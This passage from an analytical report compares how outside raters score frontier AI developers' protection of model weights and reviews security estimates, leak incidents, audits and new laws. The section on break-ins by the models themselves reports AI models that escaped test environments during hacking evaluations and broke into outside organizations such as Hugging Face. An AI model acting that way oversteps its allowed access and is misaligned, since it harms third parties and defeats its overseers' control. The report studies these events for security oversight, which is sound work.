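The evidence on security was also uneven. DeepMind's entry under Risk Treatment begins with its recommended security levels, but the entries for Meta and xAI cover misuse and loss of control and don't mention theft of model weights. A reviewer who relied on the sheet had little to compare with DeepMind's security standard.

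Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has excellent safeguards (an A, worth 4.0), average risk identification and risk analysis (two Cs, worth 2.0 each) and weak governance (a D, worth 1.0). A reviewer who weights all four equally gives it 2.25, or a C. One who puts half the weight on safeguards gives it 2.83, a B-minus, and one who puts half on governance gives it 1.83, a C-minus. All three agree on every fact about Larkfield, yet their grades are as far apart as Anthropic's and Meta's. The institute publishes only the average and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any reviewer gave to security.

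The letter grades can also make a trivial change look important. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, just below the 2.3 needed for a C-plus. The institute's table shows a drop to a C, but its text still gives OpenAI a C-plus.

Low grades don't show whether a company has a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus without publishing one, because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams and for signing general commitments. xAI, which has a framework, scored only slightly higher, with a D.

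### Earlier editions and the company survey

Neither 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had an indicator for weight security. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had 33 indicators, including a "Cisco Security Risk Evaluation", but that one measured how easily automated attacks could get a model to break its rules. The institute said it chose indicators partly for having enough public evidence. This is sensible for a report card, but it means that companies can keep a subject out of the index if they all stay silent about it.

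The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had 35 indicators. Its recommendations touched on whether security commitments match the threat only once, in advising Anthropic to provide clearer evidence that its "deployment and security safeguards" could reduce the risks they targeted. The next edition's recommendations to Anthropic cover pauses, thresholds, prevention and military use.

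A company's framework grade can rise while its security promise gets weaker. Over the three editions, Anthropic's framework rose from a C to a C-plus and then to a B-minus, with the last rise coming after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise of a standard to stop theft by states. The reviewers sharply criticized Anthropic's retreat on pausing, but they also credited the company with detailed threat modeling, an executive responsible for the policy, and outside reviews, none of which its February rewrite had weakened. Two members had also left the panel and one had joined, which could by itself move an average by a third of a letter.

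FLI also sends companies a survey, which could provide evidence that isn't public. The 2026 survey had 35 questions in four parts: whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. No part is about protecting model weights. One question is about whether staff get only temporary access to versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests. That matters for insider misuse, but an employee could have such access without being able to copy the model.

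The most relevant survey question is how far each company has implemented its safety framework, which for some companies includes security levels. Google DeepMind answered that everything its framework required for the risks it had detected was "fully implemented and operational". Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were asked to say what was still missing, but Anthropic's and Meta's published answers don't name anything. The answers can't be used to rank the companies, because a company with a modest framework can finish implementing it sooner.

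The Future of Life Institute says the survey is meant to fill gaps in what companies disclose, including how they protect model weights. The institute could therefore ask how many employees can read the full weights, or whether outsiders have tried to steal them in a test. It couldn't verify the answers, but they would be of little use to an attacker, and readers would see which companies declined to reply.

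### Three raters side by side

The table compares the raters' results for four companies. The SaferAI figures come from Stelling and colleagues. The column on required protection averages two marks, one for stating that protection in words and one for stating it in numbers.

| Developer | AI Lab Watch: preparing to stop top-priority state operations | SaferAI: stating the protection required | SaferAI: security measures | FLI: safety framework as a whole |
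|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | 30% | 40% | B- |
| OpenAI | 0% | 5% | 40% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 63% | 25% | C |
| Meta | 0% | 38% | 10% | C- |

Some of these gaps exist because the companies changed their frameworks between ratings, not because the raters disagreed. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and FLI's reviewers later graded version 3.2. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, too late for SaferAI's study.

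OpenAI is a cleaner comparison because all three raters considered it under the same framework, dated April 2025. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman looked for progress toward SL5, found none, and gave OpenAI no credit for preparing to stop the strongest states. SaferAI gave it 40 percent for its security measures, crediting the controls OpenAI listed regardless of which attackers they might stop. FLI's reviewers were also judging OpenAI's tests, thresholds and oversight, so they could give the whole document a C-plus even though it doesn't name the attackers it is meant to stop.

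The raters' standards also differ in how far they exceed current practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that an AI company would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. On AI Lab Watch, the best security score was 5 percent, so a company hoping to improve would find very little to copy.

A company's rating can depend as much on which evidence the rater uses as on the standard it applies. Suppose Larkfield publishes a long framework in which it promises to stop criminals, describes its controls in detail and puts a named executive in charge. Dunmere has a one-page framework, but it has announced an isolated data center designed to stop a leading state, and journalists have toured the building site. Dunmere would do far better than Larkfield on AI Lab Watch, which counts all public information. SaferAI reads only the frameworks,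 so it would score Larkfield well and Dunmere close to zero. FLI's staff could collect the news about Dunmere's data center, but FLI has no indicator for weight security, so they would have no obvious place to put it.

Raters also treat vague or unfinished promises differently. Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI no credit for saying it would later write a stricter security standard. SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent for its wording, citing a plan to limit access to a small number of experts. Stein-Perlman gave Meta zero, and wrote in August 2025 that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". Meta's plan justifies some credit for clarity, but it isn't evidence that Meta was preparing for a state attack.

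Finally, the raters differ in how far ahead they look. Stein-Perlman thinks almost all the risk comes from future models, and says current practices are worth studying mainly because they show whether companies are honest and on track. He can therefore give a zero to a company whose security is adequate for today's model. FLI's own grades suggest how much this choice matters. Its Existential Safety domain, about systems that could match or exceed human abilities, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D-plus, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. That domain covers much besides security, and different reviewers may have graded it, but its results are much closer in spirit to AI Lab Watch's than the framework grades are.

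### Two readings of Anthropic's ASL-4

Stein-Perlman credited Anthropic with wanting to stop state attackers because its 2025 policy said ASL-4 would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". But by SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic had set no usable security threshold for ASL-4.

Stelling and colleagues want a company to pair each capability threshold with a measurable sign of how well its safeguards work. Anthropic had set the capability threshold and stated the purpose of its safeguards, but not how to tell whether it had achieved that purpose.

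Suppose Larkfield copies Anthropic's sentence into its own policy and announces a year later that it has met the standard. With that wording, the announcement could mean that outside experts spent months imitating a state operation and failed to get the weights, or that Larkfield bought some security products and its managers feel confident. If Larkfield had promised in advance that a specified team of outside testers would fail in at least four attempts out of five, its announcement would be either true or false.

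The two readings address different questions. Stein-Perlman asked which attackers Anthropic had in mind, while SaferAI asked whether an outsider could tell if Anthropic had kept its word. A statement of intent is good evidence on the first question but doesn't help with the second. Stein-Perlman also agreed with much of the objection, and Anthropic's score of 3 percent on AI Lab Watch shows how little credit he gave the intention without a plan behind it.

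SaferAI's reading is the better guide to whether anyone could have relied on the promise, but a rater who gives no credit for an undefined standard has no credit to remove when the company drops it. Anthropic dropped ASL-4 in February 2026, along with its stated aim of stopping states. Under Stein-Perlman's reading, that was a loss, even though nobody could have said exactly what security Anthropic had promised.

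### When agreement counts as confirmation

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both rank Anthropic's framework first among those of the leading developers, with OpenAI's close behind. The two rankings aren't independent, because FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. In its Summer 2025 edition, FLI described the analysis in this domain as SaferAI's work.

Sharing evidence can spread mistakes. Suppose each of two raters has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a footnote in which Larkfield excludes its own engineers from the insiders it plans for. If they read the policy separately, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. If the second rater works from the first one's summary, the chance is close to 10 percent. SaferAI's summary of Anthropic's 2025 policy did make a mistake about insiders. FLI's 2026 sheets describe a later version of the policy. They mostly cite page numbers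 in the original documents, so FLI's reviewers could check the facts themselves.

SaferAI gives a company no extra credit for planning to stop a stronger attacker, and FLI's framework indicators don't cover that either. FLI's seven experts answered questions similar to SaferAI's, so they are unlikely to correct the omission.

Raters also agree about Anthropic partly because it has an executive in charge of risk, a fact that has little to do with security. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for this, while the median company got zero. FLI's reviewers praised the same role, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Both raters were right to count it, but it doesn't show whether a spy could copy the weights.

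The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also relies on AI Lab Watch, though not for security. Its count of safety research papers starts from a list that Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025, which FLI extended to May 2026. FLI counts 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. AI Lab Watch ranked the three companies in the same order for boosting safety research, which is unsurprising because the two raters share most of the list of papers.

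AI Lab Watch and SaferAI are more independent of each other on security. They chose their criteria separately, and AI Lab Watch used evidence that SaferAI left out. Both still criticized OpenAI's framework for being unclear about what its security should achieve. Because they were reading the same document, their agreement is good evidence about the document but not about how well OpenAI guards its models.

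## Outside estimates of how secure developers are in practice

Outsiders can read a developer's framework, but they mostly have to rely on what others say about how good its defenses are. Several people who know the industry have estimated which of RAND's security levels the leading developers have reached, and most say SL2 or SL3. At those levels, a developer would probably stop an opportunistic hacker and might stop a crime syndicate, but it couldn't count on stopping a foreign intelligence service. None of them has published evidence that would let a reader check the estimate.

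### Accounts from 2024

In February 2024, a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed in a public talk that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The speaker thought these labs couldn't stop even moderately resourced state operations, but didn't say which lab was at which level. The speaker had left Anthropic in 2022, when its security team was two people working part time. The team had grown to a few dozen members by the time of the talk, so much of the speaker's inside knowledge was out of date.

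The speaker also said that SL5 might be five years away. That figure came from RAND, and the speaker admitted not knowing enough to judge it, so it isn't a second estimate.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies in coordination with the State Department. Its leaders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that some people took their laptops to a coffee shop to work, and that various assessments of the security problem were "totally untethered to reality". To protect their sources, they didn't say which company had which problem, so readers can't tell how many companies the worst stories came from.

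Edouard Harris also said that American AI work was being stolen "on a routine basis", though the article gives no example. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment didn't explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the leading labs in an essay that year of treating security as an afterthought and comparing themselves with ordinary startups. He worried most about research ideas, writing that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and that some talked too freely at parties. He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights wouldn't matter much, but that the labs would need years to prepare to protect later models whose theft would.

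Aschenbrenner offered one piece of evidence that readers could check, Google DeepMind's first framework, which had its own security scale from 0 to 4. He took it as an admission by the company that it was at 0. He also thought the labs could improve quickly by copying trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

These accounts are now mainly of historical interest because they came out before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections and before Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2.

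### The missing copycat

Gladstone also heard about a security official at one lab who reportedly wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. The story is at least third-hand, since an insider told Gladstone and Edouard Harris told the newspaper. But the reasoning is tempting, so other people have probably used it too.

The absence of public lookalike models does not show that no model has been stolen, because a spy agency has little reason to reveal a theft. Releasing a lookalike would alert the victim and invite retaliation. The agency could run the stolen model privately to help with hacking or weapons research. If it stole training methods, companies in its country could use them to build models that looked original.

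Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign agency stole its model last year. If such an agency would release a recognizable copy only one time in ten, then seeing no copy should lower Larkfield's estimate to about 28 percent. If the likely thief were instead a hacker who would publish the model nine times in ten, seeing no copy should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 4 percent. The official's reasoning is therefore fairly good for ruling out theft by such a hacker, but almost useless for ruling out theft by a foreign agency.

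A similar model wouldn't prove that someone stole the weights, either, because a rival can also copy a model through distillation, by training on its outputs. Anthropic (2026) covered such copying in a September report on the misuse of its models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs Anthropic accused. Such copying is some evidence of how well Anthropic checks its customers, but very little evidence of how well it protects its weights.

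### Estimates since 2025

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the most specific estimate in her May 2025 talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She said that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. Some other labs seemed to be much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. Her task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so she probably had access to more inside information than most outsiders.

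She also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's SL2 measures include keeping weights only on servers, so a lab that allowed this hadn't fully implemented SL2.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, August 2025) called the most advanced American AI research "critically vulnerable" and said Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting the labs. The claim about targeting is a judgment about what a state would want to do, and it doesn't establish that any attempt succeeded.

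By mid-2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It offers little evidence for that level but notes that some controls exceed it. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved software run on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure. The company also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, but it does so through the network, and SL4 calls for limits built into hardware. A few such controls don't bring a company to SL4, because RAND's lists are cumulative and a thief will look for whatever controls are missing.

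The essay also raises a problem with giving each company a single security level. Developers keep internal versions of their models, some with the safeguards removed for testing, and these may be more dangerous than any model they sell. A company could be at SL3 on average and still leave its most dangerous model on a less secure research system. The essay recommends that companies protect the riskiest internal versions against at least OC4 operations.

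RAND itself is more cautious and doesn't rate any developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures for the lower levels of protection for research ideas. They think companies could probably start on the third level now but might need government help with the top two.

### What Anthropic says it has reached

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* says the company built its security program to stop most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It says stopping sophisticated insiders, or states with new methods of attack, would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

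The report also includes the list of excluded attackers that Anthropic removed from its policy the same month. Readers can therefore still learn which attackers Anthropic plans for, but Anthropic can change that description in the next report.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the insiders and nation-states it excludes. What Anthropic says about itself is credible because it is embarrassing. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because it presumably can't inspect their defenses and because the claim supports its argument that no company should have to meet such a standard alone. That claim does, however, agree with every outside estimate above.

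Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to target. As Anthropic makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

### How much the agreement is worth

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. The former Anthropic employee had discussed the subject with two of the RAND report's authors and said they had influenced the talk. Thiergart works with people from the companies and uses RAND's security levels. The 2026 essay may partly repeat what others had said. If all of them relied on the same dozen security engineers, their agreement adds little evidence that the estimates are right.

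Insiders also see only part of a company. A researcher may know that colleagues keep weights on laptops but not that the security team would notice if anyone copied them, and a security engineer may know the monitoring system well but not what a contractor's account can reach. People who talk to outside investigators may have more complaints than those who don't, and most of the people making estimates want companies to do more.

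An accurate estimate can also become outdated as attackers improve. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's September report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That may be too strong, since The Next Web took the same report to show that attacks had become cheaper, not new. But SL3 means being able to stop a crime syndicate, and syndicates have improved, so a company that had just reached SL3 in May 2025 and changed nothing since would probably be below it now.

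### Leaks and break-ins

Known incidents offer a partial check on these estimates. Most of the incidents below come from Thiergart, from the podcast interview with Nevo that Rodriguez and Harris published, and from *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* gives details of the first leak of March 2026. The sources don't use RAND's classes for these incidents, so the classes in the table are approximate.

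| Incident | Who was behind it | What got out | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, made public in 2024 | An engineer with inside access (OC3) | Over 500 documents about chip design | None reported |
| Meta, 2023 | Apparently one person who already had the model | The first Llama model | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker, class unknown | Private information from its internal messaging system | None reported |
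| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nobody had to break in | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of a new model | None reported |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The company itself, by mistake | The source code of its programming tool, Claude Code | None reported |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors and a small online group (OC1 or OC2, with some inside access) | Use of the restricted model Mythos Preview | None, according to Anthropic |

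Llama is the only one of these incidents in which weights got out, and it is weak evidence of how well companies protect models they want to keep secret. Nevo didn't consider the leak a major security event, because Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. None of the other incidents is known to be the work of a state.

The Mythos incident is the most revealing, because Anthropic had restricted the model over its hacking ability. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them was an outside contractor for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that knowledge from an earlier data breach helped them. A security executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the break-in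 had needed only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a good guess.

Anthropic gave a somewhat different account in August, according to the blogger's summary. In that account, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to several models. The two accounts probably describe the same incident, or different parts of it, and neither describes an attack that required a state's skills.

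Anthropic took nearly two weeks to find out that the contractors could use Mythos Preview, its most restricted model, and then ended their access within 90 minutes. That would not have stopped them if they had copied the weights, but by Anthropic's account they used the model through a vendor's environment and never reached the weights. The Next Web reported that they didn't get into Anthropic's core networks either. The incident is therefore good evidence of weak controls at Anthropic's suppliers, but poor evidence about the security of the systems that hold the weights.

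### Break-ins by the models themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models, while being tested for hacking ability, had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. ITPro reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Anthropic then found that Claude had broken into outside organizations during similar tests, though it hadn't copied itself out.

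RAND's classes cover only operations by people, so they leave out these attackers. The victims were also other organizations, and the reports contain no claim that any developer's weights leaked. However, SL5 depends on keeping machines that hold weights cut off from the internet, and OpenAI failed to do this for its test systems. Those systems may be much less secure than the ones that store the weights, but the failure is a reason not to accept a company's word that a network is isolated.

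### What silence about theft is worth

The public knows of no case in which a state stole a leading developer's weights. This is weak evidence that no state has done so, because the victim would have to notice the theft and disclose it for the public to know.

Victims of break-ins can be slow to notice them. The Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack had access to Microsoft and several US government departments for about 14 months before it was detected. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office criticizes Anthropic for taking roughly three months to discover the first of its models' break-ins, and for not starting to look until two days after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models. A careful spy would probably be harder to detect, because they would try to avoid leaving traces like those a model leaves in its test records when it attacks third parties.

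Companies also have reasons not to disclose thefts. The news could scare off customers and investors or reveal to the thief what the company knows. Nevo said that private companies often try to play down breaches. The public may also find out late. Aschenbrenner dated the Google engineer's theft to 2022 and 2023, but the government announced the arrest only in 2024.

Suppose companies notice half of all thefts of model weights by states and disclose half of those they notice. The public would then hear of one theft in four. If states had stolen weights five times, there would be about a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) that the public had heard of none of the thefts.

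Silence isn't evidence of theft, though. The former Anthropic employee expected that states had already stolen important secrets, and Edouard Harris called theft routine, but neither pointed to a stolen model. The most anyone can say is that the public record can't rule out past thefts.

Voluntary disclosure helps somewhat. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to. He found the report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst.

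### What an audit would reveal

An audit could replace some of this guesswork, depending on what it checks. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security program with three general standards: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. None of the three covers whether a particular class of attacker could steal a model.

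Suppose Larkfield requires two people to approve any access to its weights. An auditor samples a year of access records, finds two approvers listed on every request, and passes the company. A red team then finds an old backup of the weights that the approval system doesn't cover, and copies it within a week. The auditor was right that Larkfield followed its approval rule, but only the red team's test showed that a thief could get around it.

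If Larkfield's defenses stopped all ten independent attempts by a red team, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 5 percent, Larkfield would have to stop about 60 in a row, and no company will pay for 60 imitations of a state operation. To assess defenses against the strongest attackers, an auditor would therefore have to combine a few tests with judgment about the design.

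Anthropic has published little of this kind. In October 2026, it said it had completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming", but the test it described was an attack on its biological weapons filters, not an attempt to steal weights. According to Anthropic's list of changes to its policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust could request a review of the security appendix, which METR's review didn't cover.

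Such a reviewer would need the full text. The August report lists ten security controls, and the blogger notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. A reader of the public version therefore can't tell a strong control from one with a large exception. The redactions may well be justified, since a thief could use the caveats to find weaknesses.

### What the law will require

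Governments have so far examined what models can do more closely than how well companies guard them. DW reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their release. Such a review can show that a model would be dangerous if stolen without examining whether someone could steal it.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't require such audits.

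How much an Illinois audit reveals about the risk of theft will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the developer's own framework, the auditor can test the defenses against a particular attacker only if the framework specifies one. Google DeepMind's framework would let an auditor use RAND's security levels. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to maintaining its existing protections, and an auditor could confirm that it had done so without assessing whether a nation-state could steal the model weights.

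The European Union's code, by contrast, requires signatories to name the attackers their security should stop, which would give an outside tester an attacker to imitate. But a company has to name states only if it expects them to be a threat, and what it tells the AI Office about its defenses is self-reported.

Incident-reporting rules could reveal thefts that no audit would catch, if a theft counted as an incident. Under California's law, a theft counts in its own right only if someone dies or is injured as a result. KQED reported that even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the state's AI law. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested counting any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it had yet harmed anyone. Companies would then have one less reason not to report a theft, but they still couldn't report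 thefts they hadn't noticed.
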